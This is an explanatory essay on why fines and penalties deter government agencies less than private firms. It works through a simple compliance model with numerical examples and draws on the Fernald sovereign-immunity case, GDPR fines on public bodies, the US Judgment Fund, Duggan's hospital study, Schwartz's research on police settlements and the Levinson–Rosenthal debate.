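# Why fines and penalties deter government agencies weakly

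## What is a fine supposed to do, and which public bodies can be fined?

A fine is money that an offender must pay to the state as punishment for breaking a rule. Courts and regulators use fines to enforce laws on pollution, workplace safety, data protection and much else. Fines differ from damages, which go to the people the offender harmed, and from reprimands, which are published findings of wrongdoing that require no payment.

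Most of the theory about fines concerns private firms, but many of the same laws bind public bodies, meaning organisations that a government owns and funds, such as ministries, city water departments, public hospitals and state-owned companies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) reports that regulation covers tens of thousands of them in the United States alone. Konisky and Teodoro, among others, argue that fines lose much of their force when the offender is a public body. This matters wherever a government runs something hazardous, such as a uranium plant or, perhaps in future, a laboratory that builds advanced AI systems. Judging the argument requires knowing how fines work on firms, where the theory is clearest.

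### The standard model

The usual starting point is an essay of 1968 by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker set aside theories about criminal character and assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, applied the idea to firms under environmental rules. Let c be the cost of complying with a rule, p the chance that a violator is punished, and F the size of the fine. The product pF is the expected penalty. A firm that cares only about profit, and is indifferent to risk, complies when

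c < pF.

Suppose a factory must install a filter that costs 1 million. Regulators catch and fine one violator in five, so the probability of being fined, p, is 0.2, and the fine is 6 million. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 6 million = 1.2 million, which is more than the filter costs, so the factory buys the filter. If the regulator halves its inspections and p drops to 0.1, the expected penalty falls to 0.6 million and the factory doesn't buy it. Cutting the fine to 4 million instead has the same result, since 0.2 × 4 million is only 0.8 million.

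Compliance costs differ between firms, so a given penalty leads only some of them to comply. If ten factories' filters cost 0.25 million, 0.5 million and so on up to 2.5 million, an expected penalty of 1.2 million leads the four with the lowest costs to comply, and one of 2.4 million leads nine to comply. Heyes points out that full compliance requires an expected penalty above the highest compliance cost in the industry, which budgets and legal limits usually prevent.

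In this model, a fine is meant to make the offender take account of harm that it would otherwise leave others to bear. According to Heyes, the expected penalty should ideally equal the damage that one more violation causes. The fine is not meant to raise revenue, and nobody would ever pay it if the threat worked perfectly.

### Certainty, severity and who learns from a fine

The formula gives p and F equal weight. A one-in-five chance of paying 6 million and a three-in-five chance of paying 2 million both give an expected fine of 1.2 million. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, explain that people who dislike risk should respond more to an increase in the fine, and people who enjoy risk more to an increase in the chance of punishment.

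The evidence on whether the probability or the severity of punishment matters more is mixed. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that probability matters more. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of research on crime, reaches the narrower conclusion that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment that follows. Students in laboratory experiments have tended to respond more to severity. Earnhart and Friesen gave hypothetical scenarios to environmental managers at American chemical plants and found them equally sensitive to both. The managers were only stating their intentions, and none of the plants had received a penalty in the 24 months before the survey, so the result is better evidence of how managers reason than of how plants behave. A decade later, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen,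 2023) still described the existing findings as mixed.

A fine can also deter both the body that pays it (specific deterrence) and others who see it (general deterrence). Under the strict model, a firm that already knew p and F learns nothing from its own fine, so it should change its conduct only if it now expects closer inspection or a larger penalty next time. Earnhart and Friesen tested this with a scenario in which a plant pays a fine and then faces the same p and F as before. Managers still said they would do more to comply. One explanation is that people underestimate their chance of getting caught until it happens; another is that a recent, vivid event weighs heavily in their guesses about the future. A study that follows only the punished body will miss any effect on others.

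### What the model takes for granted

Heyes calls the model "very stylized" and lists several simplifications, including random inspections and firms that care only about profit. Three more assumptions matter for public bodies.

For a fine to deter, somebody must lose personally when the organisation pays. In a firm, the shareholders lose, because they keep whatever is left after the bills are paid. A fine of 6 million leaves them 6 million less, and they can press managers or replace them. The loss can also exceed the fine. Konisky and Teodoro cite studies in which offending firms lost market share and share value. A public body has no owners who keep a surplus, and its managers answer to elected officials and voters.

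For a fine to deter, the fined body must also bear the loss itself. Economists use the term soft budget constraint for the expectation that a parent government (the government that owns a public body and sets its budget) will cover that body's losses. If the parent government in the filter example refunds half of any fine, the expected penalty drops from 1.2 million to 0.6 million, and the filter no longer pays for itself.

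The parent government may also pay for the filter. If it covers a share a of compliance costs and a share b of fines, the body complies when (1 − a)c < (1 − b)pF. With both shares at one half, the sides are 0.5 million and 0.6 million, and the body still complies. If the parent government covers a larger share of fines than of compliance costs, the fine deters less than it would without this support. Konisky and Teodoro give a reason to expect that money for compliance will be hard to get. The head of a public body has to win political support for higher charges or new capital spending, whereas a firm can often pass the cost on to its customers.

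Finally, the regulator must be willing to punish. The p in the formula is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the regulator acts on what it finds. If inspectors detect one violation in five and fine only half of those, p is 0.1, and the 6 million fine no longer deters. In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) list the burdens of imposing a fine: staff time, negotiation, court costs, appeals and political pressure. As evidence of these burdens, they note that fines usually fall far below the legal maximum, even though violators tend to respond to larger ones. Their study concerns industrial polluters, so regulators' reluctance to punish is not limited to public bodies.

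### Four kinds of public body

Whether an offender can be fined depends partly on its legal form. Two US statutes, the Clean Water Act and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which governs hazardous waste, allow civil penalties only against a "person", and each defines the word. The US Supreme Court set out the definitions in a 1992 opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, after Ohio tried to collect fines from the federal Department of Energy over its uranium processing plant at Fernald.

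A ministry or agency is part of the central government and is funded from a budget that the government sets. In the American case, neither definition of "person" included the United States when the Court ruled, so the penalty clauses did not apply to it. Congress has since added federal agencies to the hazardous-waste definition.

A city or county, by contrast, usually has its own legal identity and its own income from taxes and charges. Both definitions list municipalities, so a regulator can fine a city sewage works for a discharge that would bring no such fine at a federal plant. Local taxpayers or water customers then pay the fine. Closing the works is seldom a realistic threat, since residents have no other.

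A government corporation is a government-owned company that sells something, as the Tennessee Valley Authority sells electricity. The hazardous-waste definition explicitly includes government corporations. They are more like the firm in the model than a ministry is, because they have customers, prices and accounts, but they have the government in place of shareholders.

In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and an outside organisation, often a company or a university, runs it for a fee. The operator is a separate legal person, so a regulator can often pursue it even where the law shields the owner. Ohio tried this at Fernald, a plant with a similar division of roles, by suing two companies, NLO and NL Industries, along with the Department of Energy (caption of Judge Martin's ruling in *State of Ohio v. Department of Energy*, 1990). The final cost of a fine to the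 operator depends on whether its contract lets it bill the government for the payment.

### The legal power to fine

Many public bodies cannot be fined unless a statute allows it. In the United States this is because of sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can sue or penalise the government without its consent. When the Fernald case, *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), reached the Supreme Court, only the question of immunity remained. The department and Ohio had settled the rest of the dispute and agreed how much the department would owe if it lost, a sum that the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case puts at $250,000.

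The Court distinguished punitive fines, which punish past violations, from coercive fines, which back up a court order and run until the offender obeys. The department accepted that it was liable for coercive fines. The majority held that Congress had not consented to punitive ones, because consent must be unequivocal and the wording of the two statutes was not. Later in 1992, Congress reversed this result for the hazardous-waste statute with the Federal Facility Compliance Act.

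Ohio had argued that federal plants would never comply without the threat of punitive fines. Justice Souter, writing for the majority, thought this too pessimistic. He accepted that an agency might break the law when the threat of a punitive fine would have deterred it, but he doubted that it would defy a court order, and he noted that coercive fines can cost just as much once they start to run. In the model, F is zero until a judge issues an order and may then become very large, so a federal plant has good reason to comply eventually but very little reason to do so quickly.

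Justice White, who dissented in part, replied that federal facilities broke the Clean Water Act twice as often as private industry, according to a 1988 report by Congress's audit office, and that the Defense and Energy departments' compliance rate under the hazardous-waste law was 10 to 15 percent below industry's. Such figures can be unreliable. Heyes cites a 1979 study by the same office, which found that only 3 percent of the air polluters officially listed as compliant really were. The cause of the gap is also unclear, since old weapons plants may simply be harder to clean up.

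The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and allows up to €20 million, or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more. Article 83(7) lets each member state decide whether, and how far, its regulator may fine public authorities. Whatever the state decides, the regulator keeps its other powers over them, including reprimands and binding orders.

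Member states have used this freedom differently. According to a parliamentary answer published by the Oireachtas (2018), Ireland's government first proposed to allow fines on a public body only where it acts as an "undertaking", roughly a business that supplies goods or services for gain. But the law as passed lets the regulator fine any public body, up to €1 million unless the body is acting as an undertaking (section 141, *Data Protection Act 2018*, Irish Statute Book, 2018). With a one-in-five chance of punishment, that cap limits the expected penalty to €200,000. Actual fines can be much smaller than the cap. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports a €75,000 fine on Tusla, the Irish child and family agency, over data breaches that Tusla had itself reported.

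Austria exempts public authorities from GDPR fines, but they can still owe damages. In 2024 the City of Baden had to pay €500 to each person affected by a breach that exposed 33,000 records, according to CMS, another law firm. If every record belonged to a different person and all of them claimed, the damages would total €16.5 million, far above the Irish cap.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that a fine changes a public body's conduct less than the same fine would change a comparable firm's. A higher rate of violations among public bodies would not prove it. Konisky and Teodoro argue that compliance is often harder for public bodies, because their funds need political approval and some serve as the provider of last resort in difficult conditions. In the model, this difficulty raises c but does not change pF. The claim about fines concerns the other side of the inequality, and it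 has three parts.

Part of the explanation is about money. A fine on a public body, in Konisky and Teodoro's words, "penalizes the same public that the regulator is supposed to serve", and the parent government may refill the budget afterwards. Their formal argument does not rely on this, since it assumes that a penalty has the same direct cost for an agency and a firm. The explanation about money therefore needs separate evidence, starting with who ends up paying.

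Even a fine that strains an agency's budget will deter only if its managers care about the loss. Company directors answer to shareholders and compete for capital and customers, whereas agency heads have several goals at once, no profit figure to be judged by, and little fear that their agency will close.

Finally, regulators may depend on the services of the body they oversee, see its managers as fellow public servants, or expect it to win relief from a court or a legislature. If that makes them punish public bodies less often, p, the probability of punishment, is lower, and fines deter weakly because regulators rarely impose them. More frequent fines could then work, unless problems with the money and the managers also weaken deterrence.

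## Where does the money go when a public body pays a fine?

When a regulator fines a private factory, the shareholders lose the money and the state gains it. When a government owns the factory, the same taxpayers may both bear the loss and benefit from the gain. Critics therefore object that such fines only move public money around. Whether they are right depends on who receives the money and whether the parent government replaces what the public body lost.

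### Three routes for 6 million

Suppose the factory in the filter example is a public plant. The filter costs 1 million, the chance of punishment is 0.2 and the fine is 6 million.

If a national regulator fines a national ministry's plant 6 million, and fines go to the national treasury, the money moves from the ministry's budget to the treasury. The government as a whole loses only what it spent on inspectors, lawyers and accountants. At the next budget round, the treasury decides whether to restore the ministry's money. It can easily afford to, because the fine brought in the same sum.

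Now suppose the plant is a city sewage works and the fine goes to the state government. Public money as a whole is again unchanged, but the city is 6 million poorer. If its residents make up a tenth of the state and the state spends the money evenly, they recover 0.6 million as state taxpayers and lose 5.4 million. Money can also move from a higher government to a lower one. If Ohio had won the Fernald case, national taxpayers would have paid the agreed sum to the state. The penalties that the EU's Court of Justice imposes on member states also move money between levels of government.

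Money can also leave government altogether when a public body owes damages or a settlement, as the City of Baden did after its data breach. No public account receives that money, so the government loses the full amount.

The table gives the gains and losses, in millions, if the parent government replaces half of what its public body pays.

| Who receives the 6 million | Public body | Parent government | Body and parent together |
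|---|---|---|---|
| The parent government's own treasury | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Another government | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| People outside government | −3 | −3 | −6 |

The public body loses 3 million in every row, so where the money goes makes no direct difference to it. The destination matters to the parent government, which gains 3 million if the fine goes to its own treasury and loses 3 million otherwise.

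### The share that the parent government makes good

Let b again be the share of a fine that the parent government reimburses, through a special grant or a larger budget the following year. The public body's expected penalty is then only p(1 − b)F. As in the earlier example, reimbursing half the fine cuts this to 0.6 million, and a plant that must pay for its own filter does not install one.

A much smaller refund would have changed the decision. The full expected penalty was 1.2 million, only 0.2 million more than the cost of the filter, so the plant would not buy the filter once the refunded share, b, exceeded one-sixth. If the filter cost 0.25 million, the plant would still buy it with nearly four-fifths of the fine refunded. Among the ten factories in the earlier example, refunding half the fine would reduce the number that comply from four to two.

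A regulator could try to offset the refund with a larger fine. The fine would have to exceed c / (p(1 − b)), which is 10 million if b is 0.5 and 50 million if b is 0.9. If the parent government refunds the whole fine, no fine is large enough. Legal limits such as Ireland's €1 million cap also rule out most of these increases.

So far the plant has decided whether to install the filter, but a large investment often needs the parent government's approval and money, and then the parent's own losses matter. If the parent's treasury receives the fine, it collects F and returns bF to the plant, which loses (1 − b)F. The parent's gain equals the plant's loss, so together they lose only the administrative cost of the case. If that cost is 50,000, the expected loss from leaving the filter out is 0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000. A parent government that looked only at its accounts would not spend 1 million to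 avoid that loss.

If the fine goes to another government, the parent government and the plant together face the full expected penalty of 1.2 million, whatever the value of b, which only determines how they split the loss. A parent government that controls the plant's investments then has a financial reason to buy the filter. On this reasoning, a fine that stays within one treasury can work only through the public body's own budget, and it fails if the treasury gives the money back.

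### The soft budget constraint

Governments seldom announce that they have raised a budget to offset a fine, so b is hard to observe directly. Economists have instead studied the more general idea of the soft budget constraint, which János Kornai set out in his 1980 book *Economics of Shortage*. A private firm that keeps spending more than it earns eventually runs out of money, so its constraint is hard. A parent government can soften an organisation's constraint by adjusting its subsidy to whatever the organisation earns or loses.

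In an extreme case, a county decides that its hospital should have 100 million a year to spend and tops up the hospital's own income to that level. A hospital that earns 40 million gets a subsidy of 60 million. If it also has to pay a fine of 6 million, the subsidy rises to 66 million and b is 1. If it earns an extra 6 million instead, the subsidy falls to 54 million. In each case, the hospital has 100 million to spend after paying any fine.

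Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, tested this for extra income. In 1990 California created a programme to support hospitals that treated many poor patients. The 23 counties that owned hospitals of last resort paid into a fund, and the federal government matched every dollar. The fund paid hospitals where uninsured patients and those on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme, accounted for at least 25 percent of costs. These hospitals got between $240 and $1,052 for each day of a Medicaid patient's stay, and the rate rose with the share of poor patients. The payments came to more than $1.7 billion in the first year and raised the hospitals' revenues by about 45 percent.

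Both public and private hospitals could qualify for the programme, so Duggan could see what happened to the money in each. He compared 371 hospitals' finances in 1990 with their averages for 1992 to 1995. For every $100 that a public hospital received, local government cut its subsidy by about $104, which is statistically indistinguishable from $100. The public hospitals' total revenue did not rise significantly. Private hospitals kept their payments and mostly added them to their financial assets.

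For-profit hospitals near or above the threshold took in about 540 more Medicaid patients a year once the programme began, and not-for-profit hospitals responded similarly. Comparable public hospitals did not take in more. Between 1990 and 1995, the share of California's Medicaid patients who went to public hospitals fell from 42.5 percent to 29.3 percent. Duggan concludes that public hospitals ignored the incentive because they could not keep what they earned.

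If public bodies ignore rewards that they cannot keep, they may also ignore fines that they do not have to bear. But Duggan studied gains, and he notes that the theory usually concerns bail-outs. A county could take back a windfall and still refuse to cover a fine, since taking money back is easier than finding more. Unusually, the counties had also put up part of the programme's money. If a county paid in $50, its hospital received $100 and the county then cut the subsidy by $100, half of the cut recovered the county's own contribution. The other half offset federal money, so recouping the contribution cannot explain the whole cut.

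Many public hospitals already treated enough poor patients to be past the threshold, and a hospital of last resort has less freedom to choose its patients. This may also explain why public hospitals did not respond. The study is therefore strong evidence that local governments offset extra income, but only suggestive evidence about fines.

### A fund that pays for federal agencies

For some payments, the law sets b. The clearest example is the US Judgment Fund, from which the federal government pays many of the court judgments against it. Before 1956, Congress had to approve money separately for most such judgments, according to the Treasury Department's *About the Judgment Fund*. Congress created the Fund to avoid these separate votes and pay claimants sooner, which also reduced the interest the government owed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Judgment Fund* describes it as an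 unlimited amount of money, available once the United States has waived its immunity and certain other conditions are met.

The Fund covers most court judgments, as well as Justice Department settlements of actual or imminent lawsuits. Under the rules in the Treasury Department's *Judgment Fund*, an agency may use the Fund only if none of its own money is legally available for the payment. If the agency has such money but not enough, it must ask Congress for more. In most cases, an agency that uses the Fund never has to repay it.

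For a typical payment from the Fund, b is 1. Congress set up the Fund to pay claimants quickly, not to shelter agencies, but the Fund also cut the link between an agency's conduct and its budget. The rules do not cover every fine. An agency that pays a regulator's penalty out of its own appropriation bears the loss unless Congress replaces the money.

Congress has tried to restore the link by making agencies repay the Fund in two kinds of case: contract disputes and cases under the No FEAR Act, which covers discrimination against federal employees and retaliation against whistleblowers. GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that the Act's repayment rule was meant to make agencies more accountable for breaking discrimination and whistleblower protection laws.

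At first, in fiscal years 2001 to 2003, agencies repaid less than one dollar in five of what they owed for contract disputes, according to FEDweek's *GAO*, a trade-press summary of an audit office report. At least 18 agencies still owed money at the end of each year. The Treasury had little power to make them pay, and the law set no deadline. An agency that repaid at that rate and never repaid the rest would have had an effective b of more than 0.8, even though the law set it at zero. In the filter example, that would reduce the expected penalty from 1.2 million to less than 0.24 million.

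The rules for No FEAR cases have since become stricter. According to the Treasury Department's *Reimbursing the Judgment Fund*, an agency now has 45 business days after the Treasury's demand to repay the fund or arrange to do so. The Treasury publishes a yearly list of agencies that do neither, so the sanction for ignoring the demand is publicity.

### Which budgets pay for police misconduct

The most detailed evidence on refunds comes from American police forces. In *How Governments Pay*, Joanna Schwartz (2016) asked cities, counties and states which budgets pay when somebody sues the police and wins or settles. Using public records requests, interviews and emails, she contacted the jurisdictions with the 70 largest police agencies and 70 with smaller ones, and got enough detail from 62 of the large and 38 of the small. In earlier work, she had found that the officers themselves almost never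 pay, and that they covered 0.02 percent of the more than $735 million awarded over six years.

Schwartz found that half of the 100 police agencies studied already contributed in some way to payouts, which commentators had mostly assumed came from a jurisdiction's general fund. Contributing made no difference to many of these agencies, because the jurisdiction gave them the money first or covered any excess, although commentators had mostly assumed that the police would behave better if the money came from their own budget.

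Between 2012 and 2014, Chicago put an average of about $16.5 million a year into its police budget for lawsuits, but payouts averaged more than $52 million a year, and the city covered the rest. Halving the payouts would have saved the department nothing, because they would still have exceeded this allocation. The department couldn't have kept unspent lawsuit money for other purposes anyway. On paper, the police paid about a third of the bill, but another settlement cost them nothing. Deterrence depends on b for the next payment, meaning the share that someone else covers, and in Chicago that was 1.

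Other agencies did lose money. The Illinois State Police received $50,000 a year for lawsuits, paid out about $3 million, and made up the difference with money meant for cars and computers. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department had to take an average of almost $3.5 million a year from other parts of its budget. Schwartz could examine the arrangements of 17 agencies that paid from their own budgets. Ten of them, including seven state agencies, reported real financial effects, and the other seven appeared to have few or none. Overall, lawsuits had no financial consequences for at least 60 percent of the largest agencies.

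Who pays first also matters. Missouri reimburses the Kansas City police for up to $1 million of lawsuit costs a year, and the department pays anything above that from its own budget, which is the reverse of Chicago's arrangement. The California Highway Patrol pays ordinary settlements itself, but one of its lawyers told Schwartz that a single payout of more than $10 million would go to the legislature and come from a separate state account. A $9 million settlement would therefore cost the patrol more than an $11 million one. Similarly, a regulator that raises a fine to make up for expected refunds may push it past the point where the parent government has to pay.

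Governments can instead make agencies pay from their own budgets. Washington, D.C. requires this for settlements of less than $10,000 in cases pending for less than two years. The official analysis of that law opposed raising the agencies' budgets to match, because that would remove their reason to control the cost.

Small towns often face a harder constraint, because they buy insurance and an insurer has no duty to keep a police force open. In Idaho, an insurance pool told counties to meet eight requirements for their jails or see their coverage drop from $3 million to $1 million, and 36 of 44 counties complied. The village of Lincoln Heights, Ohio, disbanded its 16-member police force after its insurer raised the premium to more than a tenth of the force's budget. Some towns that closed their forces then relied on the county sheriff, which made closure a more credible threat than it would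 be for a city's only sewage works.

Schwartz's findings concern settlements with individuals, and a regulator's fine may work differently. A city that settles with dozens of people each year will plan for the expense, but a public body that is rarely fined may have no arrangement for paying. Schwartz also did not establish that the forces that bore the cost behaved better. She calls the evidence sparse. Some officials told her that liability costs led them to reduce risks, and others said they would have done so anyway.

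### Who loses when nobody makes good the fine

If a parent government refunds nothing, b is 0 and the public body bears the full fine. But the body has no shareholders to absorb the loss, so it must spend less on something, earn more or borrow. The Minnesota State Patrol told Schwartz that it had postponed buying equipment and filling vacant posts to pay for lawsuits. Such cuts harm staff, road users and anybody else who relies on the patrol, few of whom had any say in the conduct that led to the payment. The UK's data regulator has used this reasoning to justify fining public bodies less, arguing that a fine on a public service punishes its victims twice.

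A fine can also make the original problem worse. If the public plant has set aside 1 million for a filter and is fined 6 million, it may cut the filter first. A private firm could borrow for an investment that would save it money later, but a public body may need permission to borrow, and its parent government may be as unwilling to lend it money as to refund the fine. Regulators can reduce this risk by suspending part of the fine on condition that the body fixes the fault.

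Refunding the fine does not protect the public either, because it moves the loss from the body's own users to the parent government's other services, its taxpayers, or future taxpayers if it borrows. Inkster, a Michigan town of 25,000 people, raised property taxes by an average of $178 per household to pay a $1.37 million police settlement. Chicago planned to issue bonds in 2014 partly to repay $100 million in loans that had covered legal judgments. Lawrence Rosenthal, a former senior lawyer for the city, recalled that when it had to budget more for police lawsuits, it had less for testing poor children for lead poisoning. "Those kids were paying those tort judgments, not the police officers," he said. Schwartz gives no figures for the lead programme to support his recollection, but the police department confirmed to her that lawsuits had not forced it to cut overtime or equipment.

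Rosenthal nevertheless argues in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability* (2007) that such payments put useful pressure on governments, because elected officials would rather spend the money on something more popular. Officials therefore have a political reason to prevent the next lawsuit, even if the agency at fault pays nothing. He points out that legislatures keep passing laws that protect governments from lawsuits, which they would have little reason to do if officials did not mind the payouts. This is good evidence that officials care about losing money, but weaker evidence that they make agencies safer in response, since a new immunity law also stops the losses.

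His argument depends on the money leaving the officials' control, as it does with damages and fines owed to another government. When a ministry pays a fine into its own government's treasury, the same officials can still spend the 6 million as they like.

### When a fine only moves money around

The objection is true when the parent government receives the fine and gives all of it back to the public body. Nobody is then better or worse off, apart from the cost of the paperwork. Any effect on conduct has to come from publicity or the investigation itself.

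When the parent government receives the fine and keeps it, the government as a whole loses nothing, but the public body has 6 million less to spend, just as if the parent had cut its budget. When the fine goes from one government to another, such as from a city to a state, the total amount of public money stays the same. But the money moves from the city's taxpayers to the state's, so the city government has a financial reason to prevent a repeat.

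The objection that a fine only moves money within government is false when the money goes to people outside it, since taxpayers or service users then lose the whole sum. But such a payment doesn't necessarily deter the agency. Chicago's police settlements cost the city tens of millions of dollars a year while the police department's budget went largely untouched. A fine of a few hundred thousand dollars paid into the national treasury could put more pressure on a ministry, if the ministry had to find the money in its own budget and its managers minded losing it.

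## Why does an agency head feel a fine less than a company director does?

Even when a fine comes out of an agency's own budget, it deters only if the people in charge mind losing the money. In a company, a fine can affect directors' own income and careers through ownership, pay and the threat of bankruptcy. These links are weaker or absent for an agency head, and scholars disagree about whether politics takes their place.

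### How a fine reaches a company director

Suppose the factory that needs the filter belongs to a company with a profit of 30 million a year. A fine of 6 million cuts that year's profit to 24 million. A director who owns 1 percent of the shares loses about 60,000, and if her bonus is 2 percent of profit, she loses another 120,000. Shareholders who blame her can vote her out or sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, and an outsider can buy the company more cheaply and dismiss its directors. Lenders may charge more for the next loan, and a company that cannot pay its debts goes bankrupt.

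Through her shares, the director bears the same small part of the fine and of the filter's cost. The filter would cost her 10,000, and going without it would cost her 12,000 in expected penalties. She therefore chooses the filter, as a sole owner would.

An agency head owns no share of either sum, so she may not weigh the two equally. Let w be how much she minds losing 1 million to a fine, relative to how much she minds finding 1 million for compliance. Leaving refunds aside, she complies when

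c < w × pF.

For the director, w is 1. The agency head buys the filter in the example only if her w is above about 0.83. If her w is 0.5, the fine affects her as if the parent government refunded half of it. If her w is zero, she doesn't mind the fine at all, and no fine, however large, will deter her.

### The same fine inside an agency

An agency with a budget of 30 million that pays a fine of 6 million has 24 million left for its work, and nobody's income falls. The head may still mind, because she cares about the service or dreads complaints about it, but preventing the next fine also takes money from the service. In Rosenthal's example, a city spends more on its police force's internal affairs division, which investigates misconduct, to reduce lawsuits. This leaves less money to hire officers, and voters may care more about seeing police on the street.

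An agency also gains less than a company from avoiding a fine, because the company keeps the money as profit and the agency might not get to keep it. The Chicago police could not spend unused lawsuit money on anything else, and California's public hospitals lost their extra income to subsidy cuts.

The public is the agency's nearest equivalent to shareholders, but it has less control. A dissatisfied shareholder can sell at any time, whereas a taxpayer has to move away, at considerable cost. Voters also choose a whole government at once. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), when it refused to give guards at a privately run prison qualified immunity, a defence that protects public officials from many lawsuits. It did so partly because a firm whose guards are too aggressive will pay more in damages and may lose its contract to a competitor. The Court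 thought that voters rarely consider how a single part of the government performs, and that civil service rules can make it harder for a department to reward or punish its staff.

Rosenthal thinks the Court exaggerated this. The Court did not identify any rule that prevents public employers from dismissing staff who injure people, and elected officials have reasons to want agencies to perform well. Public managers can therefore lose their jobs over serious failures, but the fine itself may have little to do with the dismissal.

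Bankruptcy is usually a remote threat to a government agency. As a lawyer for Chicago, Rosenthal regularly deleted from his staff's briefs the argument that the city might stop providing police and fire services if courts made it pay for the mistakes of police officers and firefighters. Law schools teach this argument about companies, which do leave a business when liability costs too much, but he thought no politician would ever propose ending police services. He overstated the point, since some small towns closed their police forces when insurance became too expensive, though they could rely on the county sheriff.

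### What if agency heads want bigger budgets?

An agency head may want money for her agency even if she can't keep any of it. In the economist William Niskanen's model, the heads of public bodies try to get the largest budget they can. Oates and Strassmann (1978), in *The use of effluent fees to regulate public sector sources of pollution*, applied this model to public bodies that pay fees for the pollution they discharge.

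The assumption matters in the filter example. Suppose the head of a public sewage works wants to run as large a service as possible, and the works already spends its whole budget on necessary costs. She would have to cut the service to pay for either the filter or the expected penalty. The filter costs 1 million and the expected penalty is 1.2 million, so she buys the filter, just as the director would. Because she wants a larger budget for the service, w equals 1, even though she gains nothing personally from the money.

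The works can receive more money than it needs when its managers know the true cost of the service and the politicians who fund it do not. The head can then pay a fine out of the surplus without cutting the service, so she has little reason to prefer the cheaper option. By this reasoning, the same fine could change the conduct of an agency with a tight budget but not of one with a surplus.

An agency head who wants a larger budget can also use the threat of a fine to ask the parent government to pay for a filter. If the parent government agrees, the threat has worked at no cost to her. But if it refuses and then refunds the fine, the fine gives her no reason to ask again.

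### Levinson: governments respond to votes

In 2000 the law professor Daryl Levinson argued that nobody can reliably predict how a government will respond when a court makes it pay. Until then, according to Rosenthal, the Supreme Court and leading scholars had assumed that damages deter governments the same way they deter companies. Levinson objected that government "cares not about dollars, only about votes". A payment therefore deters elected officials only if it costs them political support, and the conduct that led to it may have won them more support than the payment loses them. For example, random police searches of young men in dangerous neighbourhoods may lead to many successful lawsuits but be popular enough for the mayor to continue them.

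Levinson also showed that a majority can still approve a harmful policy when the government pays full compensation. Suppose a regulation would benefit six of a town's ten citizens by $2,000 each and cost the other four $4,000 each. The total harm of $16,000 exceeds the total benefit of $12,000. If the town compensates the four in full and divides the bill equally, each citizen pays $1,600 in tax. The six still gain $400 each, so they vote for the regulation.

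Levinson argues that compensation can even make harmful policies more common, because people who have received money have less reason to campaign against the policy. Small groups with a lot to gain may also persuade officials to adopt policies that cost the public more than they are worth. In his example, a homeowners' association lobbies the government to seize a nearby property its members dislike. All taxpayers pay the owner's compensation, while the association's members get most of the benefit.

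The argument about compensation applies less well to fines, because a fine leaves the people harmed uncompensated and they may keep complaining. A fine can also exceed the harm. In the town of ten, a fine of more than $20,000 would cost each citizen more than $2,000 in tax, so the six would lose by voting for the regulation. Levinson's example therefore shows only that a payment equal to the harm may be too small to deter, not that payments have no predictable effect.

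Levinson's argument concerned breaches of constitutional rights and the seizure of private property, but Rosenthal points out that it should cover ordinary accidents too. Few voters want an unsafe sewage works, but officials can cut maintenance and spend the money on something voters notice more.

### Rosenthal: paying costs votes too

Levinson's account of how governments make decisions seemed right to Rosenthal, but it did not explain why Chicago employed risk managers and lawyers who fought claims vigorously. The city would have had no reason to do so if elected officials were indifferent to damages. Rosenthal argues that officials try to win the next election by offering their supporters an attractive combination of services and taxes. When a court orders a payment, they must raise taxes, borrow or spend less on their own priorities. Any of these may lose them votes, and the payment wins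 them few, since people who win a lawsuit think they were entitled to the money and don't feel grateful to the mayor.

On this view, officials want to prevent losses so that they keep control of the budget, even if they do not care about efficiency or the people who were harmed. This holds whether they mainly try to please a majority of voters or a few powerful groups, because they need money either way.

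The size of a payment matters, but comparing it with the whole budget can be misleading. New York City paid about $70 million between 1994 and 1996 to people who sued over police misconduct, and Los Angeles paid the same amount over corruption in a single anti-gang unit. These sums are small compared with a large city's total spending, but Rosenthal argues that the relevant comparison is with the money officials are free to move around, which is hard to measure. If a city has a budget of 1 billion and has committed 95 percent of it to salaries, pensions and debts, a fine of 6 million is 0.6 percent of the whole budget but 12 percent of the 50 million that officials can still allocate.

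Officials may also expect to have left office by the time a fine is imposed. If a mayor saves 1 million on the filter this year and the fine comes six years later, her successor may have to pay it. Rosenthal answers that most politicians plan long careers and may still hold office then, perhaps a higher one. This is less convincing for an appointed agency head, who may have moved to an unrelated job.

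Another difficulty is that civil service protections limit politicians' control over the staff who run sewage works or patrol streets, and senior officials have reasons to hide problems from politicians. Rosenthal replies that agencies must ask the legislature for money to pay judgments, so politicians hear about the problem when the request arrives. A payment can therefore cause trouble for an agency head even if it doesn't hurt her budget, because she has to explain herself to the people who fund her agency.

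Having to ask for money to pay a fine can embarrass an agency head. The US Judgment Fund pays without Congress voting on each payment, which removes an occasion for questions as well as the cost to the agency's budget. A parent government that wants to protect services from a large fine could refund the money but still make the agency head request it in public, although how much she would mind depends on whether anyone is watching.

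### What immunity laws reveal

Rosenthal's main evidence is the laws that protect governments from lawsuits. When he wrote, the US federal government and 49 states had laws that gave them substantial protection. The obvious opponents of these laws include lawyers who represent injured people, trucking firms that suffer losses on badly maintained roads, and groups that campaign against police violence. It is hard to name anyone outside government who would lobby for the laws. When he worked for Chicago, the city often asked taxpayers' groups and public employees' unions for support and never got it. He concludes that officials pass the laws because they themselves want to keep control of the money.

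He finds a similar pattern in patent law. Congress had made the states liable for damages if they infringed patents, but the Supreme Court struck down that law in 1999. Patent owners had been influential enough to get it through Congress, so they might have been expected to win similar laws in the states, but no state passed one. The states were less willing than Congress to put state money at risk.

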